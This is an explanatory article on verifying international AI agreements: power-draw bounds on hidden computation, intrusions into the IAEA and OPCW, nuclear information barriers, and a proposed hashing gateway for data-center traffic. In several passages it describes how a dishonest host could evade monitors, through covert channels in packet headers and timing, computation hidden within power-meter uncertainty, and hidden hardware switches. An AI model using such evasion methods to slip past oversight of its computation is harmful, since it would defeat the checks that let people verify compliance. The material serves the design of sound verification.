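# How an AI treaty inspectorate could hold less sensitive data through on-site processing and split keys

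## The data an AI treaty inspectorate would collect, and who might steal it

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Researchers have proposed agreements that would limit how states and companies train or use powerful AI models, with an inspectorate to check compliance in the data centers where this happens. The inspectorate could be an international body or a rival state, and the state or company it inspects is the host. Technical papers usually call the host the prover and the inspectorate the verifier.

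Such an inspectorate is still a proposal. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible agreements by how well states could verify them. They judged that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues surveyed six layers of checking, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. They cautioned that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

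If the data from checking a host's computations is detailed enough to settle whether the host complied, it can also reveal the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. An inspectorate that collected such data on its own servers would become a target for intelligence services.

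### A simple rule and the data that could test it

Suppose a treaty allows only registered models to run in a particular data center. A model is a trained AI system, made up mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the system responds. The host enters each permitted model in a register, perhaps after safety tests, and promises that its chips will run nothing else.

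The word "only" makes the rule hard to check. Baker and colleagues break verification into separate claims. Two apply here: that the declared work was what the host said it was, and that the same machines did no undeclared work. An inspectorate could confirm that a registered model ran at noon and still not know what the other chips were doing.

The least intrusive check is to count AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting a data center, counting its chips and setting up cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. States could start this immediately if hosts let the inspectors in. The count reveals how much computing hardware the host has, which rivals can already estimate roughly from its investments and power supply. Inspectors can use the count to work out the most computation the facility could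 do, but not which models it runs.

A meter on the supply cable records how much electricity the chips draw, and the inspectorate can check whether the declared work accounts for it. These power readings are mostly harmless, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which observers recovered a model's architecture, the arrangement of its internal parts, from a graphics chip's magnetic emissions. Programs running on the same machine have also recovered it from power and energy counters.

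Network traffic reveals far more. A large model is spread across many chips that constantly exchange data, and Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy a random sample of this traffic to compare with the host's declarations. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the speed of the connections out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that text answers can leave but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training cannot. That would help enforce a limit on large training runs without anyone reading the traffic. It would not help with the example rule, because registered and unregistered models both send out text. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the contents, which can include customers' questions, pieces of the weights and code that shows how the host trains its models. If the host encrypts the traffic, it must share the key for a tap to be useful, which can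 weaken its security.

Memory contents are the most direct evidence. A chip has to load a model's weights to run it, so a snapshot of the chip's memory shows which model is there. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secured processor beside each AI chip that could save such snapshots and compare them with the declared work. A full set of snapshots from the chips running a model is also a copy of that model, and anyone who holds it can run the model without paying to train it.

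For this rule, the most useful data are also the most dangerous to lose. Harack and colleagues also assume, with deliberate pessimism, that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. The questions in the network traffic would then be state secrets.

Baker and colleagues warn that the taps and sensors used to collect data could themselves conceal functions for espionage or sabotage. Their remedies include simple, open designs that all parties vet, physical scans of the devices by the host, and hard limits on how much data a device can send out. They expect these precautions to be difficult, and an inspectorate might need millions of devices if it used one per chip.

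### How much a power meter can establish

In a preprint dated 18 November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an inspectorate could rely on only power readings, which are at the harmless end of this range. They asked how much computation ran, regardless of the model, which is a narrower question than the one the example rule poses.

Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. The energy per operation depends on the chip's number format, the values it multiplies and the voltage at which it runs, none of which can be measured by a meter outside the chip. The same energy total can therefore come from a few operations that use a lot of energy each or many that use little. In the study's threat model, the host controls everything that runs on the machine and may want to hide some of it. The inspectorate trusts its own meter and has a separate way to confirm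 that the declared work ran.

The result is β (beta), the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0 would mean that no computation could be hidden, and a β of 1 that an amount equal to the machine's full capacity in that format could be. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a format in which the chip runs faster.

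Two limits determine β, and the smaller one counts:

- energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F)
- capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. ΔP is the uncertainty about the power the machine draws for everything besides computing, F is its peak speed in the declared format, and γ is the ratio of its peak speed in the hidden format to F. The energy limit is the energy that the inspectorate cannot account for, converted into operations. The capacity limit is the machine time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work raises the energy limit and lowers the capacity limit, so the worst case for the inspectorate is where the two are equal.

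The values in the formula come from running matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of AI models, on Nvidia A100 data center chips. Declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The hidden operation that used the least energy took 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. With the chip's published peak of 312 trillion operations a second and a γ of 2, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26. It equals the capacity limit when declared work fills 42 percent of the machine, where β is 1.16.

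That figure is a calculated ceiling. It assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheating host at once, and the authors do not show that a real machine can achieve this. The figure of 0.41 comes from an experiment on a second A100, in which the authors ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, one honest and one with undeclared work added. The added work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and the total still looked like an honest run. With only a meter and a check on the number format, the true worst case for this chip lies between these two figures.

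| What the inspectorate knows or assumes | Worst-case β | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format | at least 0.41 | experiment on one A100 |
| The same | at most 1.16 | calculation from A100 measurements |
| It also re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | at most 0.34 | calculation with an assumed hardware difference |
| Hidden work also resembles one of two measured AI workloads | at most 0.071 | the same, with a restriction on the cheating host |
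| The chip's overhead is also that of a busy chip | at most 0.059 | the same, with all restrictions in place |

The low figures at the bottom call for caution. Re-running the declared work lowers the ceiling only if the inspectorate knows the clock speed at which the host's chip ran, which no deployable method can establish today. Otherwise the ceiling stays near 1. The measurements also come from a single chip model and rely on the chip's own energy counter, whereas a real inspectorate would use an outside meter. The paper gives no version of the formula for a whole facility.

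To re-run a computation, the inspectorate's computers need the model, the code and the inputs, which are the secrets it seemed able to avoid collecting by using a power meter. A β of 0.059 would still be a poor guarantee for the example rule, because an unregistered model that someone has already trained may need only a few chips to run. Baker and colleagues expect small deployments of this sort to fit inside the error margins of power meters and similar sensors. To find out which models ran, an inspectorate needs the full monitoring data, such as captured traffic, from which secrets could be read.

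### Intrusions into existing inspectorates

Intruders have already targeted the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency said the details came from an old server it had shut down some time earlier, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). Nobody had wiped the server, according to a specialist's blog post, Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

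Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was confident that the hackers had no safeguards information, meaning what inspectors learn about states' nuclear activities, but admitted "We don't know everything" (The Jerusalem Post, *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*). Hours later, the hackers released what they described as confidential documents and satellite images, and claimed access to a newer server. Two outside experts doubted that the material came from inspections, according to a Reuters story published in The Forward as *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Reports from the time do not establish who the hackers were, how they got in or whether they had reached a second server.

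A 2018 operation against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, arrived that April on diplomatic passports to break into the OPCW's network over Wi-Fi. Dutch military intelligence interrupted them, and they abandoned their equipment, which was in the trunk of a rental car beside the OPCW's property. They had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analyzing chemical agents for the organization. UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* says that Russia reportedly dismissed the allegations, and that the OPCW said cyber-related attacks on it had increased since early 2018. Neither account mentions any data lost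 in the April operation, or whether any of the other attacks succeeded.

The same indictment describes successful thefts from sports anti-doping agencies, which are also inspectorates of a kind and hold medical records. The intruders allegedly published private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, and altered some of the documents before releasing them.

In the most serious case for a treaty inspectorate, the IAEA told its member states on 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. Reuters saw the confidential report that made this claim. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters that the matter dated back "a few years" (NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). Iran called the accusation slander and said that the agency had offered no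 proof (IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The case is also the murkiest, because the public statements do not say which documents Iran had or how it got them.

An earlier newspaper investigation, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), may or may not concern the same papers. It drew on files that Israeli intelligence had acquired. It reported that Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, wrote notes on them and discussed how to answer the inspectors, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before visits. If the investigation is right, this damaged the inspections, because Iran could see what the inspectors knew.

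An AI inspectorate with full records would have more to lose than any of these bodies. Someone who steals an inspection report on a nuclear plant must still build the plant, but a stolen memory snapshot can contain the model itself, ready to run. How much an intruder would get depends on what data the inspectorate is designed to hold.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

The designs that keep records away from the inspectorate rely on ordinary cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a sentence to a terabyte of weights, into 256 ones and zeros. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash. The register in the example could therefore be a list of hashes,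 one for each permitted model, and the inspectorate would hold no weights.

A host could also send the inspectorate a hash of each day's network log and keep the log itself. A hash sent in advance is called a commitment, because if the host later edits the log, it will no longer match the hash. The host could still have hashed a false log in the first place. A hash can also reveal the data if the data could only be one of a few things, since an outsider can hash each possibility and compare the results. Well-designed schemes prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing.

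A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. The signer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. If a network tap signed its readings, the inspectorate could tell whether the host had altered them afterwards, much as signatures on medical files would have helped reporters spot the doctored ones. The scheme fails if the private key leaks. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would sign statements of their own location, and point out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

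Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A thief who copies an encrypted archive also needs its key, so the key must be guarded. The owners can use a split key, which is divided into shares held by different parties so that no one party can open the archive alone.

Four types of design are meant to keep readable records out of the inspectorate's hands. The oldest comes from nuclear disarmament, where an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures, lets inspectors measure a warhead but see only a yes or a no. In the second, the host keeps the records and sends out hashes, and the inspectorate may demand a check of the records behind some of them. In the third, computers inside the host's facility do the checking and release only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". The fourth encrypts the records under a split key and stores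 them in a sealed archive that the parties open only by an agreed procedure. For AI, all four exist as proposals and partial prototypes.

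## Information barriers in warhead verification

Arms treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on stored warheads, or on warheads awaiting dismantlement, would need evidence that the object inside a closed container is a warhead. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons in a pattern that depends on the isotopes present, the amount of each, and their shape. An inspector with a good detector could use this pattern to recognize a warhead, but could also infer its design.

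The US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed one of the first information barriers in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). According to MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (1998), such a barrier must guarantee to the host that no secret measurement reaches the inspectors, and assure the inspectors that the result they see is accurate and authentic.

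### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose the host declares that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors watch the host's staff place the container in front of a detector. The equipment also measures background radiation, because a source hidden behind a wall could distort the reading.

Each gamma ray that strikes the detector's crystal produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. Electronics turn the pulses into numbers and sort them by energy. The resulting spectrum, a histogram with peaks at energies typical of particular isotopes, is secret. A processor in the same sealed enclosure uses the peaks to calculate, for example, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material. It then compares the ratio with a threshold that both parties know. A green light comes on if the ratio is below the threshold, and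 a red one if it is not. MacArthur explains in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the light is safe to show because it reveals only which side of an unclassified threshold the secret value falls on.

*Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper by a Russian-American team, describes equipment that displays the result after a fixed time, presumably so that the length of the calculation reveals nothing. The equipment then destroys the secret data. If anyone opens the case during a measurement, a sensor triggers the same destruction and cuts the power to the detectors.

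The equipment has an open mode for rehearsals, in which an unclassified radioactive source replaces the warhead and both parties can see the full spectrum and check the processor's calculations. In closed mode, which is used for the warhead itself, they see only the lights.

An information barrier also depends on controlling what people bring in. MacArthur and colleagues warned that the barrier would be useless if someone could carry in their own radiation detector, even a film badge of the kind that records a worker's dose. According to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), Russian experts who reviewed Brookhaven's design wanted everyone to wear special clothing and have their eyeglasses, rings and hearing aids checked.

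### Attributes and templates

The plutonium example is an attribute check, in which the parties agree on a few properties that a warhead must have. One design, AVNG, checks that plutonium is present, that its isotope ratio is below a threshold, and that its mass is above another. An attribute check needs no genuine warhead for comparison, but it accepts anything with the right properties, so a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as a weapon. The thresholds can also reveal something about the design. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues made both criticisms in a 2014 paper in the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*.

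A template check compares an inspected item's whole radiation pattern with one recorded from a reference warhead. Nobody has to interpret the spectrum, so a cheaper, less precise detector is enough, and a measurement takes minutes, while an attribute check may take hours, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). But someone has to store the secret template, and the inspectors need to trust that the reference warhead is real. They could pick one at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a state would not deploy dummies.

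If the reference is false, any fake that matches it passes. A Sandia National Laboratories panel pointed out that all the items a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*). Genuine warheads of one type also differ slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which a good imitation could exploit.

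### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven built a prototype of its Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) in the early 1990s. The prototype paired a high-resolution germanium detector with a purpose-built computer whose only memory was four removable cards.

The first card held the program. The inspectorate supplied the second, which contained a check code for each word of the program. Before the processor ran a word, a circuit compared it with its code, and a mismatch stopped the machine. The third card held templates and stayed under the host's control, but the computer could locate data on it only by using unscrambling data from the inspectorate's card. Neither party could therefore use the templates alone, which made this an early arrangement similar to a split key. The fourth card was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

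CIVET had no operating system, and its keypad was a set of plain switches that could not interrupt the program. Its main processor was an Intel 80186, whose complete specification was available, down to the pattern of metal on the chip. Kütt and Glaser classify CIVET as an attribute system, although its menu also offered template comparison.

The Russian reviewers praised the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the absence of an operating system. They were less happy with the commercial compilers and software libraries, for which they had no description. They also said a program could work correctly until it detected a secret signal, such as a radioactive label on the object, and then give a false result.

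Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) separated secret from public circuits more strictly. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two physically identical computers in a welded stainless-steel case, separated by a steel plate about a centimeter thick. The "red" computer reads the detector and handles secret data, while the "black" computer runs the keypad and a four-line display. They exchange light signals through pinholes in the plate.

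These signals are almost entirely whole-number codes. The black side sends a number that stands for an instruction, such as "start measuring". The red side answers with another number, and the black side displays the fixed message stored for it. None of the permitted signals carries a spectrum. The three signals that are not number codes involve the hashes and public keys described below, and all three are sent before the red side has read anything secret.

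To check an item, the red side reduces its gamma spectrum to 17 energy groups and compares each with the template. It squares each difference, divides the square by the expected statistical variation plus an allowance for differences between genuine items, and in effect averages the 17 results. A score below 4 counts as a match. Expected differences alone would give a score of about 1, so the limit allows typical deviations of up to about twice the expected size.

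Two cryptographic checks protect the inspectors. In the first, they enter a number of their choice, and each computer calculates a hash from that number and its own software. The hashes must match those from an identical machine whose software the inspectors already trust. Because the number is new each time, a rigged program could not simply store the correct hash in advance.

The second check protects the template from substitution while the host stores it. The host and the inspectors each supply a random number, and the red side combines the two into a private key. Neither party can work out the key from its own number. The red side signs the template with the key and loses the key when the power goes off.

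In the first TRIS, a commercial analyzer that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the sealed case, and the software check did not cover one programmable chip. Checking the case for tampering with an electromagnetic scanner took about 20 minutes. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes a version with the analyzer inside the case and a way to read back and hash the chip's contents. It also reports tests of a thermal camera that needed only a few seconds of recording and found all but the smallest of several holes that an expert had drilled in a steel case and then repaired.

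*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia system that puts the red and black sides in separate enclosures and turns the circuit boards so that X-rays show them more clearly.

### From prototypes to treaties

Decades of work produced many working machines, but no treaty has used one to confirm that an object is a warhead. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one radiation detector had ever been used in a nuclear weapons limitation treaty. It was a simple neutron counter that Sandia developed and maintained, most recently for New START, the US-Russian treaty whose term ended in February 2026. Inspectors used it to confirm that an object the host declared non-nuclear was not emitting too many neutrons, a reading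 that reveals no warhead design.

| System | What it checks | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| New START neutron counter | that a declared non-nuclear object is not a weapon | adopted in a treaty |
| CIVET | gamma spectra of warheads and components | prototype, used in US government exercises |
| TRIS | match with a gamma-ray template | prototypes; a simpler predecessor was demonstrated at two US nuclear sites in 1997 |
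| US attribute measurement system | six attributes | prototype, from a period of joint demonstrations with Russia around 2000 |
| UK-Norway barrier | a cobalt source, later a plutonium isotope ratio | two prototypes |

*Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) records that CIVET checked warheads and their parts in exercises for the US energy and defense departments, but the US government was both host and inspector. Kütt and Glaser set a higher standard. The host must be willing to let the machine measure its secret items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the answer. In 2019 they judged that no system had met both conditions at once.

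### The hidden switch

The host confirms that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets (certification), and the inspectorate confirms that its readings are accurate (authentication). Seager and colleagues gave priority to protecting secrets and concluded that the host must supply the equipment, whereas inspectors under earlier missile treaties had brought their own radiation detectors.

A machine that has measured a real warhead may still contain traces of the secret data. MacArthur and colleagues noted that, in a simple design, the detector and processor stay classified after the warhead is gone, so even the manufacturer's technicians might be unable to repair them. The host therefore wants the case to stay shut after a measurement, while the inspectors want to open it because that measurement is the one they most need to trust.

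Inspectors are looking for a hidden switch, which Kryukov and colleagues define as anything that could selectively affect the results. A hidden switch needs a mechanism that changes the result and a secret channel that turns the mechanism on. The channel could be a radio signal, a flash of infrared light or a mark on the container. Testing the machine with known sources beforehand may not expose the switch, because the host can leave it off during tests.

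Kryukov and colleagues thought that inspectors with complete documentation could find a switch in software, because they could examine every instruction. They considered documentation insufficient for hardware, because it does not show how the silicon inside each chip is actually arranged. The same problem limits the hash check in TRIS, because the host's chips calculate the hash, and an altered chip could return the correct value and still falsify the measurement.

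Designers have tried four main remedies.

**Joint design.** The parties design the circuits together, so that each knows what the machine should contain. Kryukov and colleagues recommended buying ordinary parts from different makers on the open market and using two-layer circuit boards, on which every connection is visible. But the Princeton team warned in its INMM paper that the host could secretly study the shared design for ways to subvert it and then tamper with the chips during manufacture. Earlier researchers had altered a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. In 2014 inspectors had no reliable way to detect such a change.

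In random selection, the host supplies, for example, ten identical units, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered only one unit, the inspectors have a one in ten chance of using it. If the host has altered all ten, the nine that are taken apart will contain evidence of it. This works only if the inspectors can recognize an alteration, so the problem of the dopants applies here too. Some alterations might also take effect only at a certain temperature or age, and the inspectors may not reproduce those conditions in their laboratory.

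Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around a simple 1970s processor, the 6502, in an Apple IIe home computer. The chip has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it and mapped its entire circuit. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s hid a switch in it to subvert a warhead inspection decades later. In tests on small laboratory sources, not warheads, the machine clearly distinguished 150 measurements of a cobalt source from 150 of cobalt with a weak cesium source added. Each measurement took two to three minutes. Inspectors would still have to prove that the chip in front of them was an unaltered 6502, and they could not tell its age from the name on the package because a company still makes the chip.

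Another Sandia project instead ran an information barrier on commercial equipment with machine learning. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues report in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification* that it identified weapons-grade material with over 90 percent accuracy. At 90 percent accuracy, an inspection of 1,000 items would produce about 100 wrong answers.

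Sandia's newer designs divide the machine between the parties. Polack and colleagues proposed a chain of simple modules through which data flow in only one direction, so that the processor at the end, which has access to the most data, cannot send commands back to the detector. The parties could supply alternating modules. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that replaces the microprocessor with a chip whose circuits the user configures. This leaves fewer unused functions to exploit and allows one barrier to serve many sensors.

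A year later the same group proposed that the host supply the red side's hardware and the inspectorate supply its firmware, the program built into it. Each party would also bring its own black side, so that it could read the result on equipment it trusts (Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*). The host no longer writes the program used to check it, but the inspectorate's program now handles the host's secrets, so the host must make sure that the program cannot leak any of them. The inspectorate still runs its program on chips that the host chose.

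### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid the electronics in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They used a physical version of the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Princeton team's workshop paper explains it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds X marbles, she prepares two buckets with 100 − X marbles each. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, and then counts 100 marbles in each bucket, whatever the value of X.

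For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam passes through the object, and detectors behind it record how many neutrons get through at each position. The detectors are tubes of gel that contain tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass. A tube can keep its bubbles from one exposure and add more in the next, so the host can preload it with the complement of the count expected from a genuine warhead. In this invented example, the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles:

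| | Tube A | Tube B | Tube C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles expected from a genuine warhead | 700 | 450 | 900 |
| Host's preload | 500 | 750 | 300 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Bubbles from an altered warhead | 700 | 600 | 900 |
| Total for the altered warhead | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,200 |

Real counts vary at random. For a total of 1,200, the typical variation is the square root of 1,200, or about 35, so the extra 150 bubbles in tube B stand out. The variation doesn't reveal the measurement either, because it depends only on the total, not on how the total divides between preload and measurement. The inspectors could have generated the same flat pattern from random numbers without the inspection.

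A dishonest host could preload the tubes so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at the last moment which set of tubes goes with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead they trust. With one reference and one fake, there is an even chance that the fake gets the wrong tubes. With n objects, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), where β is the chance that a wrong pairing passes anyway because of random variation. For ten objects and a β of 0.1, that is 19 percent, and more rounds reduce it further.

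Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with patterns of aluminum and steel cubes. They recorded each pattern on seven tubes. An object identical to the reference gave a total that was flat within the expected variation. Three altered patterns were unmistakably different. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminum one, gave a deviation that would occur by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, and they recommended repeat tests or a stricter criterion for differences that small. An earlier simulation suggests the method would have to be more precise, since detecting with 95 percent probability that lead had replaced 7 percent of an 8-kilogram tungsten object could take a total of 32,000 bubbles per detector.

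The host must first record the pattern of its own warheads, without the inspectors present, to prepare the preloads. The inspection never records that pattern because each tube holds only the agreed total when the bubbles are counted. The inspection therefore produces no secret measurement for a barrier to protect. The inspectors can examine the tubes after use, which the host would not allow with a classified processor.

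The preload still contains the secret, however. If the neutron beam failed to start, the tubes would show the preload and so reveal the complement of the warhead's pattern. Marleau and colleagues pointed out that any failed test reveals part of the secret, even when the host is honest and the object was only out of position. Small misalignments could add up over many successful tests until a pattern emerged. The panel also objected that a trusted reference warhead must be present at each inspection, so someone has to guard it continuously between inspections.

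*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a variant developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which puts a secret encrypting filter between the warhead and the detector. Sandia's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (2025) argues that both universities in effect replaced a digital barrier with a physical one. Sandia's own concept loads no secret into the equipment, so inspectors might be able to watch the whole measurement.

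### Restricted analysis of chemicals

Chemical weapons inspectors use a looser information barrier. The OPCW checks whether chemical plants are making substances listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A full analysis of a plant's samples could expose trade secrets, so some companies insist on a restricted mode of analysis, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*.

The inspectors' main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a mass spectrum for each, a pattern that identifies the substance. In restricted mode, inspectors compare these spectra only with the OPCW's own database, not with general chemical libraries. The database held data on about 5,000 listed chemicals in the mid-2010s, and the OPCW still maintains it under rules updated in its *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons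 Convention* (2006), guidance for American companies, describes software that accepts a match above 80 percent and displays only the chemical the inspectors are looking for. American rules limit the analysis to checking for undeclared listed chemicals, unless the parties agree otherwise.

This barrier is much weaker than the one in TRIS. The instrument records the whole sample and the computer stores the data, but the software limits what appears in the result. Inspectors may also bring their own instrument, whereas a warhead host would insist on supplying it.

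The OPCW acknowledges that this restriction can prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample, and that a banned chemical may be missing from the database. Impurities can also produce false alarms. The inspectors therefore divide each sample into eight portions, so they can test again if the first result is unclear. Under the American procedure, two portions are for analysis on site, four are for outside laboratories, one goes to the host state, and one stays in joint custody. A warhead barrier that has erased its data leaves inspectors nothing comparable to re-examine if a red light is disputed.

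The OPCW drops the restriction when it investigates an alleged chemical attack, so its analysts may look for any chemical. Its *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026) describes investigations that combine chemical analysis with contextual and comparative information.

### From warheads to computing workloads

A warhead of a given type stays much the same for years, so TRIS can reduce it to 17 numbers and compare them with any later item of that type. A chemical likewise keeps the same mass spectrum wherever inspectors find it. But a data center's work changes every second as customers ask new questions and developers revise their code and weights, so a recording of one day's compliant network traffic could not serve as a template for the next day's. The preloaded detectors have the same limitation, because the host must know the correct pattern in advance to prepare its complement.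 Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations need neither neutrons nor templates, but they have other drawbacks.

An attribute check is a closer fit, because a property such as "every model that ran was on the register" can be true or false of any workload. But to test it, the processor behind the barrier must interpret new traffic each time and perhaps repeat part of the computation. A 6502 cannot do this, so the check needs modern chips with billions of transistors, which are the hardest kind to search for a hidden switch.

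A warhead barrier also gives a single result about a stationary object while inspectors are in the room. An AI facility would run continuously, and a computation would be over by the time anyone asked about it. The inspectorate would have to rely on a record made during the computation, and would need some assurance that the host had not altered it since.

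## Hashes for the inspectorate, full records for the host

A hash can give that assurance if it reaches the inspectorate before the host has any reason to edit the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes everything entering or leaving an AI data center. The inspectorate receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the records. The inspectorate can later challenge the host to submit the data behind any hash.

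The design is still a proposal. The authors simulated the gateway in software and estimated how much data the two parties would have to store, but had not built the device when they published.

### From the cable to the hash

Suppose a customer sends an encrypted question to a chatbot that runs in the monitored facility. A machine at the edge of the facility decrypts the question and passes it to the gateway, which forwards it to the AI chips. The answer travels back by the same route.

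Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has contents, such as a piece of the answer, and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery details. The gateway hashes only the contents. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that data centers rarely keep headers for long, and nobody could reproduce a hash that covered a lost header.

A dishonest host could still hide messages in the headers. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could carry about 15 bits of secret information. So the gateway overwrites every header field that the sender can choose freely. It fills unused space with zeros, but some fields must stay unpredictable, or outsiders could guess them and hijack the connection. For those fields, the host and the inspectorate generate random numbers together. Each first hands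 over a hash of a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses a combination of the two. Neither can control the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

The host could also signal through the timing of packets. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, cites a calculation that the gaps between packets on a one-gigabit link could carry up to about 82,000 bits per second. The gateway removes most of this capacity by holding packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releasing them on a fixed schedule. A chatbot typically needs 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so customers would hardly notice the delay. The host could still signal through the order in which it mixes packets from different customers, so Cankaya and colleagues would also fix the order of the connections and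 the number of packets each one sends per interval.

The gateway computes one hash for each agreed group of packets. Hashing every packet separately would keep each later check small, but the inspectorate would have to store an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for each month of packets would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

### How the host watches the gateway

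The processor that calculates the hashes handles every question and answer in readable form. The inspectorate has to rely on this processor, so it would want one it trusts, but the host would then have a rival's chip reading its customers' traffic.

The proposed safeguard is an optical splitter in the fiber that carries the hashes away. One common type, which contains no transistors or software, is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. The splitter gives the host an exact copy of whatever the processor sends to the inspectorate. The host calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them, so it would notice even a single extra byte. It would also notice a false hash, which would otherwise lead to a challenge that an honest host could not meet.

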